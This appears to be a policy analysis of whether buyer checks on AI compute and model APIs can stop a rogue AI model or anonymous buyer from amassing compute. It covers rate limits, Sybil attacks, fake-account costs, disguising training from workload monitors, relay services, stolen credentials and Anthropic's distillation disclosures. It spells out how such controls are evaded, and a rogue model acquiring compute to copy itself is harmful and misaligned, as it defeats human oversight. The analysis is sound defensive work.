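Anthropic has separate limits for requests, input text and output text. Its default input limits don't count text it has stored from a customer's earlier requests. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. AI agents tend to send the same long instructions with every request, so they can often process far more text than the stated limit.

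OpenAI's *Rate limits* also states that once a customer sends a million input tokens a minute, it should increase its traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This rule protects OpenAI's servers from surges but hardly delays a patient buyer, who could still go from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute in two and a half hours.

For a customer who runs a model around the clock, the spending cap usually matters more than the rate limit. Suppose the rate limit is 400,000 output tokens a minute and the price is $10 per million. Running at full speed costs $4 a minute, so the customer would reach a $500 monthly cap in about two hours. When a customer reaches the cap, Anthropic pauses the account until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit.

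AWS counts GPU quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs). It lists 192 vCPUs for a machine with eight B200s, so a customer with a quota of 400 could run at most two such machines. The quota applies separately in each region (a geographical group of data centres), and the customer has to request an increase in each one. A customer approved for 400 vCPUs in each of five regions could therefore run ten machines. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* describes an additional GPU quota for new accounts that covers all regions together, which prevents this.

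### Current limits and how they rise

The table shows OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard usage limits in late November 2026. The last column applies to their most capable generally available models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable.

| Level | How a customer reaches it | Monthly spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a supported country | $100 | Not listed |
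| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 of credit in total | $5,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 of credit in total | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Evaluation | Starting level for some new customers | Lower than Start | Lower than Start |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and good standing | $500 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and good standing | $1,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
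| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and good standing | $200,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |

OpenAI raises the limits automatically once a customer buys enough credit, and it lists no minimum account age. The top level requires $500 of credit, which the customer can spend on the models. Anthropic assigns customers to levels according to their history, so a new account probably has to wait longer, although customers can ask for higher limits at any time. Both companies arrange higher limits or reserved capacity for large customers.

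A buyer needs far fewer accounts at the higher of these levels. Renting enough GPUs for 10,000 instances of a large open-weight model costs about $9.3 million a month. If buying the same amount of inference from a model API cost as much, the buyer would need about 18,700 accounts capped at $500 each, but only 47 capped at $200,000. A seller that wants its limits to stop large anonymous buyers should therefore worry less about the limit for new accounts than about how easily an account reaches the top level.

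AWS starts customers with a GPU quota of zero. It raises the quota automatically as they use the service, and also on request. According to an answer in the AWS forum thread *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, AWS approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones, and may ask what the customer needs the machines for.

A quota of zero also blocks honest customers. *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on a Google forum, describes a paying customer's request for a single low-end GPU to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model, at an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month. Google's system automatically refused it without giving a specific reason.

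Limits on model access have risen quickly. *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, September 2025) reported that OpenAI had raised the GPT-5 limit at its lowest paid level from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000. That level now allows a million for OpenAI's newest models. The spending required to reach 40 million tokens a minute has since fallen from $1,000 to $500. Anthropic's Start level now allows 2 million input tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, as much as its top standard level allowed in 2025.

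### What the limits are for

Sellers introduced these limits mainly to share out scarce capacity and reduce fraud. OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to stop anyone from flooding the service with requests, give all customers fair access, and manage the load on its servers. Google Cloud says its quotas protect customers from unexpected surges in others' use. Anthropic also wants to prevent customers from accidentally overspending, and it describes its low limits for new customers as a measure against fraud and abuse.

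None of these purposes requires a cap on how much one person can buy in total. A seller with spare chips benefits when a reliable customer uses more of them, so it relaxes its limits as its capacity grows. Limits are most useful against a rogue model while its accounts are new. After that, they restrict it only if the seller finds a reason to distrust it.

OpenAI also advises customers that run apps to cap what each user can consume, and to consider reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap. This is sensible because OpenAI's limits apply to the customer's whole organisation, so without a cap for each user, one person could consume most of the organisation's allowance.

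### The Sybil problem

A buyer can get around any per-account limit by pretending to be many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) distinguished an entity, such as a person or a computer, from an identity, the name under which others know it. It proved that a peer-to-peer network, in which computers deal directly with strangers, cannot stop one entity from presenting several identities unless the network has a trusted central authority or very unrealistic assumptions hold.

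Without an authority, two participants can directly prove that they are different only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, a challenger could give each of them a hard puzzle to solve within a time limit. In Douceur's version, the challenger chooses a random number *y*, and the participant must find numbers *x* and *z* such that a scrambling function, applied to *x*, *y* and *z* together, gives a binary number ending in *n* zeros. Each extra zero doubles the work on average, but the challenger can check an answer almost instantly.

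Douceur proved four results about such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present at least ρ identities.
- If the network doesn't test everyone simultaneously, an attacker can present any number of identities by reusing the same resources for each.
- If the network accepts anyone vouched for by *q* existing members, then *q* attackers working together can vouch for any number of false identities.
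- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can present as many identities as there are honest members divided by *q*. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that is 100 identities.

Sellers of computing power are in a better position because they can rely on governments, banks and phone companies to distinguish people. But Douceur's results help explain why some of their checks don't work. A deposit tests a buyer's resources, and a buyer who can afford 200 servers can probably afford 200 deposits. A code sent to a phone tests the buyer only at sign-up, so the same phone could verify a second account unless the seller keeps a record of the number. If sellers don't compare records, one person can sign up as a new customer with each of them.

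Douceur also warned that designers may pay little attention to their system's reliance on an authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. A proposed privacy feature would have made the addresses much less useful for identifying computers. A seller that allows one account per phone number similarly relies on phone numbers being hard to get in bulk.

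### What it costs to keep replacing accounts

A seller can make a Sybil attack more expensive by banning suspicious accounts. A buyer with *N* working accounts, each allowed *L* GPUs, can use *N* × *L* GPUs. If accounts last *T* days on average, the buyer has to replace *N*/*T* of them a day to keep that capacity. If each ban costs the buyer *c* dollars, the bans add *cN*/*T* dollars a day to the cost of the attack.

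A hypothetical buyer wants 800 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each from a seller that allows eight per account. The buyer needs 100 accounts, and the GPUs cost $48,000 a day. The table shows how much the bans add to that cost.

| Average account life | Loss per ban | Accounts replaced per day | Extra cost per day | Increase in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $120 | 10 | $1,200 | 2.5% |
| 10 days | $600 | 10 | $6,000 | 12.5% |
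| 1 day | $120 | 100 | $12,000 | 25% |
| 1 day | $600 | 100 | $60,000 | 125% |

A rogue model that earned 10% more than its computing cost could absorb the 2.5% but not the 25%.

The percentage equals the loss per ban divided by what an account spends on GPUs during its life ($120 divided by $4,800 in the first row), so it doesn't depend on how many accounts the buyer has. A seller can raise it by making each ban more costly, finding bad accounts sooner, or lowering the limit. If the seller allowed one GPU per account instead of eight, the first row's increase would be 20%, because the buyer would need 800 accounts.

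A low enough limit could also stop some models from running. The large open-weight model described earlier needs about 1,000 GB of memory, more than five times what one B200 has. A buyer with eight separate one-GPU accounts would have to pass data between machines for every word the model produced, which would probably make the model far too slow. Smaller models fit on one GPU, so this limit would not stop them from running.

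Expensive chips make bans less effective. At the median price, a server with eight B200s costs about $1,534 a day, compared with $480 for the eight GPUs in the example. If the buyer used these servers, the worst case in the table would add 39% to the bill instead of 125%.

Making new customers wait before they can rent a GPU would raise the number of accounts a buyer needs. With a five-day wait, a buyer who replaced 100 accounts a day would need another 500 waiting at any time, but one who replaced only ten a day would need another 50.

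### What fake accounts cost

The phone number is usually the cheapest part of a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive a verification code for someone else. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

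Over the year to July 2025, the average price of a phone verification was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The Cambridge researchers attribute the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. Verifying an Amazon account cost $0.12 on average worldwide, although this may well refer to shopping accounts, not AWS.

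When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the supplier used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognise. At $0.26 per attempt, each successful verification would cost only about $1.24 even at a 21% success rate.

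A phone check alone therefore has almost no effect on the buyer in the example. If the buyer lost only $0.26 with each ban and accounts lasted ten days, bans would add $2.60 a day to a bill of $48,000. A loss of $120 is realistic only if the buyer also loses something else, such as prepaid credit that the seller keeps, a payment card that no longer works, or a fee paid to somebody for taking an identity check. The Cambridge index gives no price for an account that has passed a check with a passport and selfie. A loss of $600 is plausible if each account needs a new person who risks prosecution, but too high if people sell their identities cheaply.

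Accounts would probably last longer than one day unless they did something visibly wrong. A GPU seller has little reason to ban a customer who pays with a valid card and causes no complaints. If such accounts lasted 90 days, a loss of $120 would add less than 0.3% to the bill. Accounts that use stolen cards or attack other computers should be easier to find, and model sellers can find some others from the text of their requests.

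Recruiting enough people may be harder than paying them. If the seller required a different person for each account, the buyer in the example would need about 3,650 people a year if accounts lasted ten days, and 36,500 if they lasted one day. Real campaigns have used thousands of accounts, but not necessarily with a different verified person behind each. Limiting how many accounts one person can verify, as OpenAI does, is therefore more useful than adding another phone check.

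### Working out which accounts belong together

A seller that finds one bad account can look for others with the same owner, which is called account linking. Much of the data cloud companies already collect for billing and security helps with this. Besides cards, devices and internet addresses, Heim and colleagues list tax identifiers, time zones and when customers connect.

A shared card is strong evidence that two accounts belong together, but a shared network may only mean that both customers attend the same university. A seller can combine weak clues by estimating how much more common each one is among accounts with the same owner. Suppose the odds that two random accounts share an owner are 1 to 100,000. If a shared network is 500 times as common among accounts with the same owner, the odds rise to 1 to 200. If the accounts also start their machines within a minute of each other every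 day, a pattern 50 times as common among accounts with the same owner, the odds rise to 1 to 4, or a 20% chance. A third clue that was 40 times as common would raise the odds to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

This calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which they often aren't. Two colleagues in the same office share a network, work the same hours, and may use the same software, so a careless seller could count the shared office as three separate clues. Chains of links cause similar mistakes. If account A shares a network with B, and B shares a device with C, treating all three as one buyer might merge two strangers linked only through a flatmate.

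Orders are harder to falsify than personal details. If 100 new accounts each ordered the same eight-GPU machine and ran it without a break, that would be suspicious. But a seller would need more evidence, because many honest businesses also rent a popular machine and leave it on.

Network traffic can also help link accounts. Heim and colleagues note that data passing between machines suggests the machines are working on the same job, even if the seller can't tell what the job is. This helps less with inference, since copies of a finished model needn't contact each other, though they may all communicate with the same outside server.

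Account linking can make bans much more expensive for the buyer. If the seller kept finding bad accounts at the same rate, but each one led it to four others, accounts that would have lasted ten days would last about two. In the example, this would raise the extra cost from 2.5% to 12.5%. The buyer could try to keep the accounts unconnected, but that would require more cards, devices and people.

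Linking accounts also lets a seller add up a buyer's total use, which the seller would need to know to apply a legal threshold such as the 12,000,000 TPP in the November rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a single actor may be coordinating the work of all a cloud company's customers. This assumption is reasonable for an inspector checking a treaty, but a company that applied it in everyday business would have to treat every customer as a suspect.

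### Telling inference from training without reading content

Sellers could also check whether customers are using chips for their stated purpose. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify large customers, ask them to declare their planned use, and check the declaration with automated workload classification. This sorts jobs into types, such as training, inference or work unrelated to AI, based on signals such as power use and network traffic. Staff would investigate if the result is uncertain.

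Training and inference produce different signals because training has more steps. During inference, a model only passes data forwards through its weights to produce output. During training, the software also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this update distinguishes training most clearly.

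Numerical precision is an unreliable way to tell training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers have trained large models with the low-precision numbers that people sometimes associate with inference. It suggests watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory, and estimated in 2025 that this method would take up to three years to develop.

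Recent experiments show that a seller can usually recognise training without reading anything the customer has written. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, recognising 98.9% of training runs and wrongly labelling 3.06% of the other runs as training.

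Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training as other work, which earlier research had mostly not done. They tested 20 families of disguises, each with detection software that had not been trained on that family. The software's accuracy averaged 92.2%, but fell to about 43% for the hardest disguise.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power with a probe outside the chip, which a dishonest data-centre owner would find harder to fool than the chip's own readings. They used one H200 GPU, 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of measurements. After they trained it on disguised runs, it caught at least 99% of training under three of four new disguises. It caught 48% to 88% under the fourth, and at least 98% once they added a rule for detecting weight updates. The disguises also slowed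 training by 28% to 69%, so hiding it would take more GPU time.

These results come from small experiments, and a large data centre would be harder to monitor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an inspector who must work out whether training has replaced some of the inference using only a whole building's power use, averaged over short periods. Sellers of GPU time have an easier task because they can take readings from each machine.

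All three studies, however, are about detecting hidden training, whereas a rogue model would need inference to run more copies of itself. It would not have to disguise this work, because thousands of ordinary businesses do the same kind. Classification would help if the customer had lied about the purpose, for example by claiming to render films while running a language model around the clock. But a customer who truthfully declared "inference for a chatbot" would pass, regardless of who or what was using the chatbot.

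### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

As with identity checks, even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent customers if very few are guilty. Suppose a seller has 5 million accounts, of which 20,000 are bad, and its software flags 90% of the bad accounts and 1% of the good ones. It would flag 18,000 bad accounts and 49,800 good ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 20,000 | 18,000 |
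| Good | 4,980,000 | 49,800 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 67,800 |

About 73% of the flags are wrong. To get this below half, the seller would have to flag about 0.36% of good accounts instead of 1%, while still catching as many bad ones.

Workload classification has the same problem. Suppose a seller applied Rahman and Tajdari's software to 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 were training. It would recognise 989 of those but also flag about 3,030 other jobs, so three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. Rahman and Tajdari note that users can adjust how readily the software flags a job. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to catch more of it, whereas a cloud company would probably prefer fewer false alarms.

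A seller that automatically banned all 67,800 accounts would lose far more good customers than bad ones. Having employees review each account first, at 15 minutes per account, would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people. A company with 5 million customers can easily afford to do that once, but not so easily if its software produces a new list every week.

Another option is to ask only the flagged customers for identification, as Anthropic usually does. With the error rates from the earlier identity-check example (95% of impostors stopped, 2% of honest customers rejected), only about 6% of the rejections would be mistakes. This assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. The share would be higher if many of the bad accounts had willing helpers who could pass the identity check.

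### Sharing signals between sellers

A seller can link accounts only among its own customers, so it would not notice a buyer using three helpers to spread an order for 200 servers across 71 companies. If the sellers could tell when they were dealing with the same person, and agreed on a limit of one server per person across the market, the buyer would need 200 helpers.

Heim and colleagues are fairly optimistic about catching customers who split a training run between companies, because few companies can supply enough chips. They estimate that if a reporting threshold were slightly above the size of current models, a developer might need more than ten sellers to stay below it. This argument is much weaker for inference, because even a small seller can supply one useful server. Heim and colleagues still recommend a secure way for sellers to exchange information, and note that cloud companies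 already share some customer records with other businesses to prevent fraud.

Such a system would create a record of where each person rents computing power, which could reveal a company's plans or a journalist's investigation. It might also conflict with privacy law, particularly if the records crossed borders. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States.

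Sellers could reduce this risk by comparing coded versions of passport numbers instead of names. Simple coding wouldn't be enough, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and anyone who knew the method could code them all and look for matches. Better cryptographic methods let two sellers discover which customers they have in common, as the system intends, without learning anything about the others.

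Sharing suspicions would be riskier than sharing the number of accounts a person has. If the seller in the last example sent its flags to every other seller, 49,800 innocent customers might be unable to rent computing power anywhere. A customer that loses one supplier can usually find another, but a shared blacklist would remove that option. Sellers should therefore share nothing beyond confirmed cases of fraud, and a customer should be able to correct a mistake with every seller at once.

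Competition law is another obstacle. Sellers that told each other who their customers were and how much each customer bought could use the information to set prices or win each other's business, and a joint decision to refuse a customer might be an illegal boycott. An independent body could match the accounts and tell a seller only whether a customer had exceeded the common limit. Companies with cautious lawyers would probably not join unless governments explicitly authorised the arrangement.

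The system could also cover only customers who use at least the equivalent of an eight-B200 server for a month across all sellers, which would make it much smaller than a register of everyone who rents a computer. Sellers would first need a private way to add up each customer's smaller purchases. Sellers that stayed out would attract buyers who wanted to avoid the system, and the cheap marketplaces have the least incentive to join.

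## Resellers, relay services and stolen accounts

Sellers can use account linking to find out which accounts belong to the same person, but not whether that person is using them. A buyer can avoid every sign-up check by using access that somebody else has bought or stolen. This is the best-documented weakness in the argument for checks on buyers, because such access is sold openly in a large market.

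### Whose name is on the account

Authorised resellers, such as the large cloud providers and OpenRouter, resell model access with the original seller's permission. With a pooled account, several people share a subscription that one of them opened. A relay service, known in China as a "transfer station", does the same on a commercial scale without permission, forwarding its customers' requests through accounts in other names. A thief uses a victim's password or API key.

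| Route | Name on the account | What happens to the seller's checks |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised resale | The reseller's | The reseller's own checks replace them |
| Pooled account | One member's | The other members skip the identity check, but one account's usage limit covers them all |
| Relay service | Fake names, or people who lent theirs | Users skip the identity, location and ownership checks, and many accounts together defeat the usage limit |
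| Stolen credentials | A victim's | The thief skips the identity and payment checks and inherits the victim's good history and high limits |

The named customer may be perfectly real in all four cases, so a better test of passports would not help much.

A careful customer can usually tell an authorised reseller from a relay. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that authorised channels publish how they reach the original developer and belong to companies that anyone can look up. It identifies 17 "shadow APIs", services that don't disclose how they get their access. Anonymous individuals run 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Their customers include academic researchers, who used these services in 187 papers, many of them from places where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell.

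### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic has published the clearest evidence of how much one buyer can get through other people's accounts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to distill Claude, and Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies.

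Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the campaigns ran for weeks to months. Over two months, 670 exchanges is about 11 a day, which a programmer using a coding assistant could easily reach in a morning. A per-account usage limit would have to be unreasonably strict to catch accounts used at that rate.

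Usage varied widely around the average. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. If each could spend $500 a month, the cap at Anthropic's Start level, the network could have bought $10 million of inference a month. That is slightly more than it costs to rent the GPUs for 10,000 instances of a large open-weight model. The accounts probably spent much less, but a real organisation can clearly run enough accounts to make a very large purchase.

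The network had made the distillation requests harder to detect by mixing them with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic eventually linked accounts that shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and it traced some of them to particular researchers through request metadata. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour confirmed some of the findings. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, but only after millions of exchanges.

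### Seven labs by September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese labs: the original three plus Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

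Anthropic gave an earlier count of Alibaba's activity in a June letter to two US senators. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter described more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June. The table compares the campaigns for which Anthropic has given the number of both exchanges and accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
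|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs (February) | 16 million | 24,000 | Weeks to months | 11, if two months |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
| Moonshot, one operation | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 770,000 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |

Only Alibaba's peak and Zhipu's operation look unusual for a single account, and even Alibaba's peak is one request every 100 seconds. In the other campaigns, a seller would have to look at many accounts together to notice anything wrong.

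According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. Most of the accounts it used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a particular person. This customer and Anthropic had not agreed to deal with each other, and no identity check on the account holder would have revealed the connection.

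MiniMax allegedly set up its own relay service, through a shell company with no visible link to it, to collect other people's exchanges with American models. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so checks on buyers of model access can't stop it.

### The replies and the doubts

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the February claims, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, who says the whole industry uses distillation and the accusations are meant to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic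 accused three months later. His first point is fair, and Fortune (2026) also reported debate about where standard industry practice ends, but industry-wide distillation would not rebut the claim about fake accounts.

The counts and attributions warrant caution because they come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic has described its evidence but has not published most of it.

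Anthropic and the White House both described relay networks as tools that Chinese labs use to copy American models. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, replies that the labs are a handful of customers in a much bigger market, which also serves students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. If so, it must be hard to tell which of a relay's requests came from a lab, and Anthropic may have attributed some of them wrongly.

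These doubts matter a great deal in deciding whether to punish Alibaba, but much less in judging whether checks on buyers work, because the 20,000 accounts got past the checks even if they served programmers instead of labs.

### The Chinese market for resold access

Relay services usually charge about 1 yuan (roughly 14 cents) for model access that officially costs $1. Qian puts the typical discount at 70% to 90%. People who evade the checks therefore pay less than honest customers, although the checks are supposed to make access more expensive for them.

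Relay operators can sell model access cheaply partly because the companies they get it from subsidise some customers. These companies give free credit to new accounts and discounts to students, and a $200 monthly subscription allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. Relay operators obtain this subsidised access and share it among their own customers. Some also use stolen payment cards, which cost them almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how many operators do this.

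Some customers also get less than they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, each a single model sold by one of three services. Based on answers to questions designed to tell models apart, 11 of the 24 (46%) appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. When tested on models whose identity was known, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of correctly labelled endpoints, so false alarms probably explain no more than one or two of the 11. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought from the three services. Zhang and colleagues chose the services partly for their popularity, so the rest of the market could be better or worse.

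A relay's operator can also keep everything that passes through it, and records of a good model solving real programming problems are valuable training data. Chinese developers told Qian that some operators make their real profit this way. Qian could not verify this in the spring, but Anthropic's account of SenseTime's purchases has since made it more plausible.

Most suppliers specialise. Account merchants open or acquire accounts in bulk, other firms provide phone numbers or payment cards, and the relay operator buys from all of them. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale from the relay and sell it to individuals on shopping sites. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that some of this activity, such as credit card theft, is plainly illegal, while other parts only break a seller's terms of service. The division of labour among suppliers makes the market hard to shut down,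 because a seller that bans a relay's accounts leaves the account merchant free to supply the next relay.

Some suppliers can get past checks that require a passport and a selfie. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries and recruit people to complete identity checks in person. There is no reliable price estimate for this service, but scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30 on a black market for Worldcoin, a project that scans people's eyes to prove that they are unique. If a verified Claude account cost a relay $30 and provided $500 worth of access before being banned, replacing banned accounts would add only 6% to the relay's costs.

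Nobody knows how big the market is. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who says that six of its roughly 30 tenants resell access to models. The building is in Haidian, a district full of technology companies and universities, so that share shouldn't be extrapolated to other places. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) repeats a South Korean newspaper's report that there are tens of thousands of such businesses in China.

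### 10,800 relay servers or 80,000?

Server counts give a firmer idea of the market's size. In September 2026 the security company Team Cymru reported that it had scanned the internet for relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026). That growth explains why *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) gives a much lower total of more than 10,000.

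The larger figure is therefore the correct count of relays found by late September, but the more detailed findings cover only the first 10,867. They were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could have shut down most of them. Nearly all ran one of two programs by the same developer, both of which anyone can download.

Team Cymru's count may have risen from 10,867 to 80,000 in a few weeks because it found more existing servers, not because the market grew sevenfold. The number of servers also differs from the number of businesses, since one operator can run dozens and a hobbyist may run one for a few friends. Companies also use similar gateways for ordinary reasons, as Cimpanu notes, such as to avoid paying twice for the same answer.

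People use at least some of the relays heavily. Team Cymru examined traffic to 304 relays hosted in the United States and found connections from more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong. These addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. That would be a very large amount of text, but images and repeated instructions may make up much of it. The company could not read the requests, so it doesn't know what they were for.

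### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals an account doesn't have to create one or pass a check. The security firm Sysdig named this "LLMjacking" in May 2024, after it found attackers using stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, and later that year it raised the figure to over $100,000 for a more expensive model. Both were worst-case estimates, in which the thief used as much as the victim's limits allowed.

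A loss of $46,000 a day would pay for about 30 eight-GPU B200 servers at the median price. At that rate, an account with a spending cap of $200,000 a month would reach its limit in just over four days, and one with a cap of $500 would reach it in about 16 minutes. The most valuable accounts to steal are those of large, trusted customers, which have the highest limits because they have passed every test of good behaviour.

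In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139, which had collected publicly exposed customer credentials. The group used them to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and resold the access to people who made abusive images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Suing a group like this takes more work than closing individual accounts, but it can reach the people who run the business.

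More recent cases suggest theft is still common. Anthropic's September report describes criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The suspects stole API keys from several companies they had broken into and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. At Sysdig's original worst-case rate, three weeks of use would have cost the victim almost $1 million, but a thief who wants to keep a key that long has good reason to spend less.

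TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that the security firm GreyNoise set up a fake AI system as bait and logged 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Some attackers were looking for badly configured gateways that would let them use someone else's access to OpenAI's or Google's models. The figure counts attempts, many of them automatic, rather than successful thefts.

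Victims of account theft can spot misuse on their bills, a clue that sellers don't have when a customer runs a relay service. A company that normally spends $300 a day will probably notice when it spends $10,000, especially if the seller sends an alert, but one that already spends $100,000 a day might not notice for weeks.

### What bans and crackdowns have achieved

Anthropic has fought relay services harder than most sellers have. By the time of its February disclosure, it had tightened checks on student, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had favoured. In April it began asking holders of suspicious accounts for identification. In July it moved to close more loopholes, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had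 been reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, and other Chinese companies had bought access through foreign subsidiaries on Microsoft's cloud.

Nobody has published relay prices or volumes from before and after the July crackdown, so its effect is unknown. Other evidence is mostly discouraging. Qian found discounts of up to 90% after the identity checks had started, and also reports that suppliers can replace a banned relay within hours. In May, Anthropic banned a platform that gave life scientists in barred countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays behind it, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts.

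Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba allow a rough comparison over time. In its June letter, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges in the 45 days to 5 June, or 640,000 a day. In its September report, it counted 151 million from May to July. Even if all 28.8 million fell in May or June, at least 122 million came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic exposed it, or the June investigation missed most of it, and both possibilities cast doubt on how well bans work.

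Bans may still have made the business harder. The October report from IANS describes resellers setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or AWS. This must cost more than opening accounts under made-up names, so resellers presumably do it because the cheaper method has become less reliable. It also gives Anthropic or AWS a contract, a company and a director to investigate.

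Restrictions on the models themselves seem to have worked better. Zhipu tried to use Claude Fable to improve its own model's hacking abilities, but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards got in the way. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. Relays could sell access only to models their accounts could use, and Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it had offered only to selected organisations.

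Sellers could measure the effect of a crackdown fairly cheaply by buying small amounts from relays every week and recording the prices, as the Cambridge researchers did with phone verifications. A jump from 14 to 60 cents on the dollar would be good evidence that a new check was working. Sellers would also have to check which model answered, because a relay could hide the increase by supplying a cheaper one.

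### Checking a customer's customers

A seller can make its authorised resellers responsible for knowing who their customers are, instead of hunting for unauthorised ones. The unfinished 2024 Commerce proposal would have required this for foreign resellers, and the November 2026 rule on remote access covers some indirect supply. In most other cases the duty exists only in contracts. Anthropic, for example, forbids its customers to help anyone use Claude in a country it doesn't serve.

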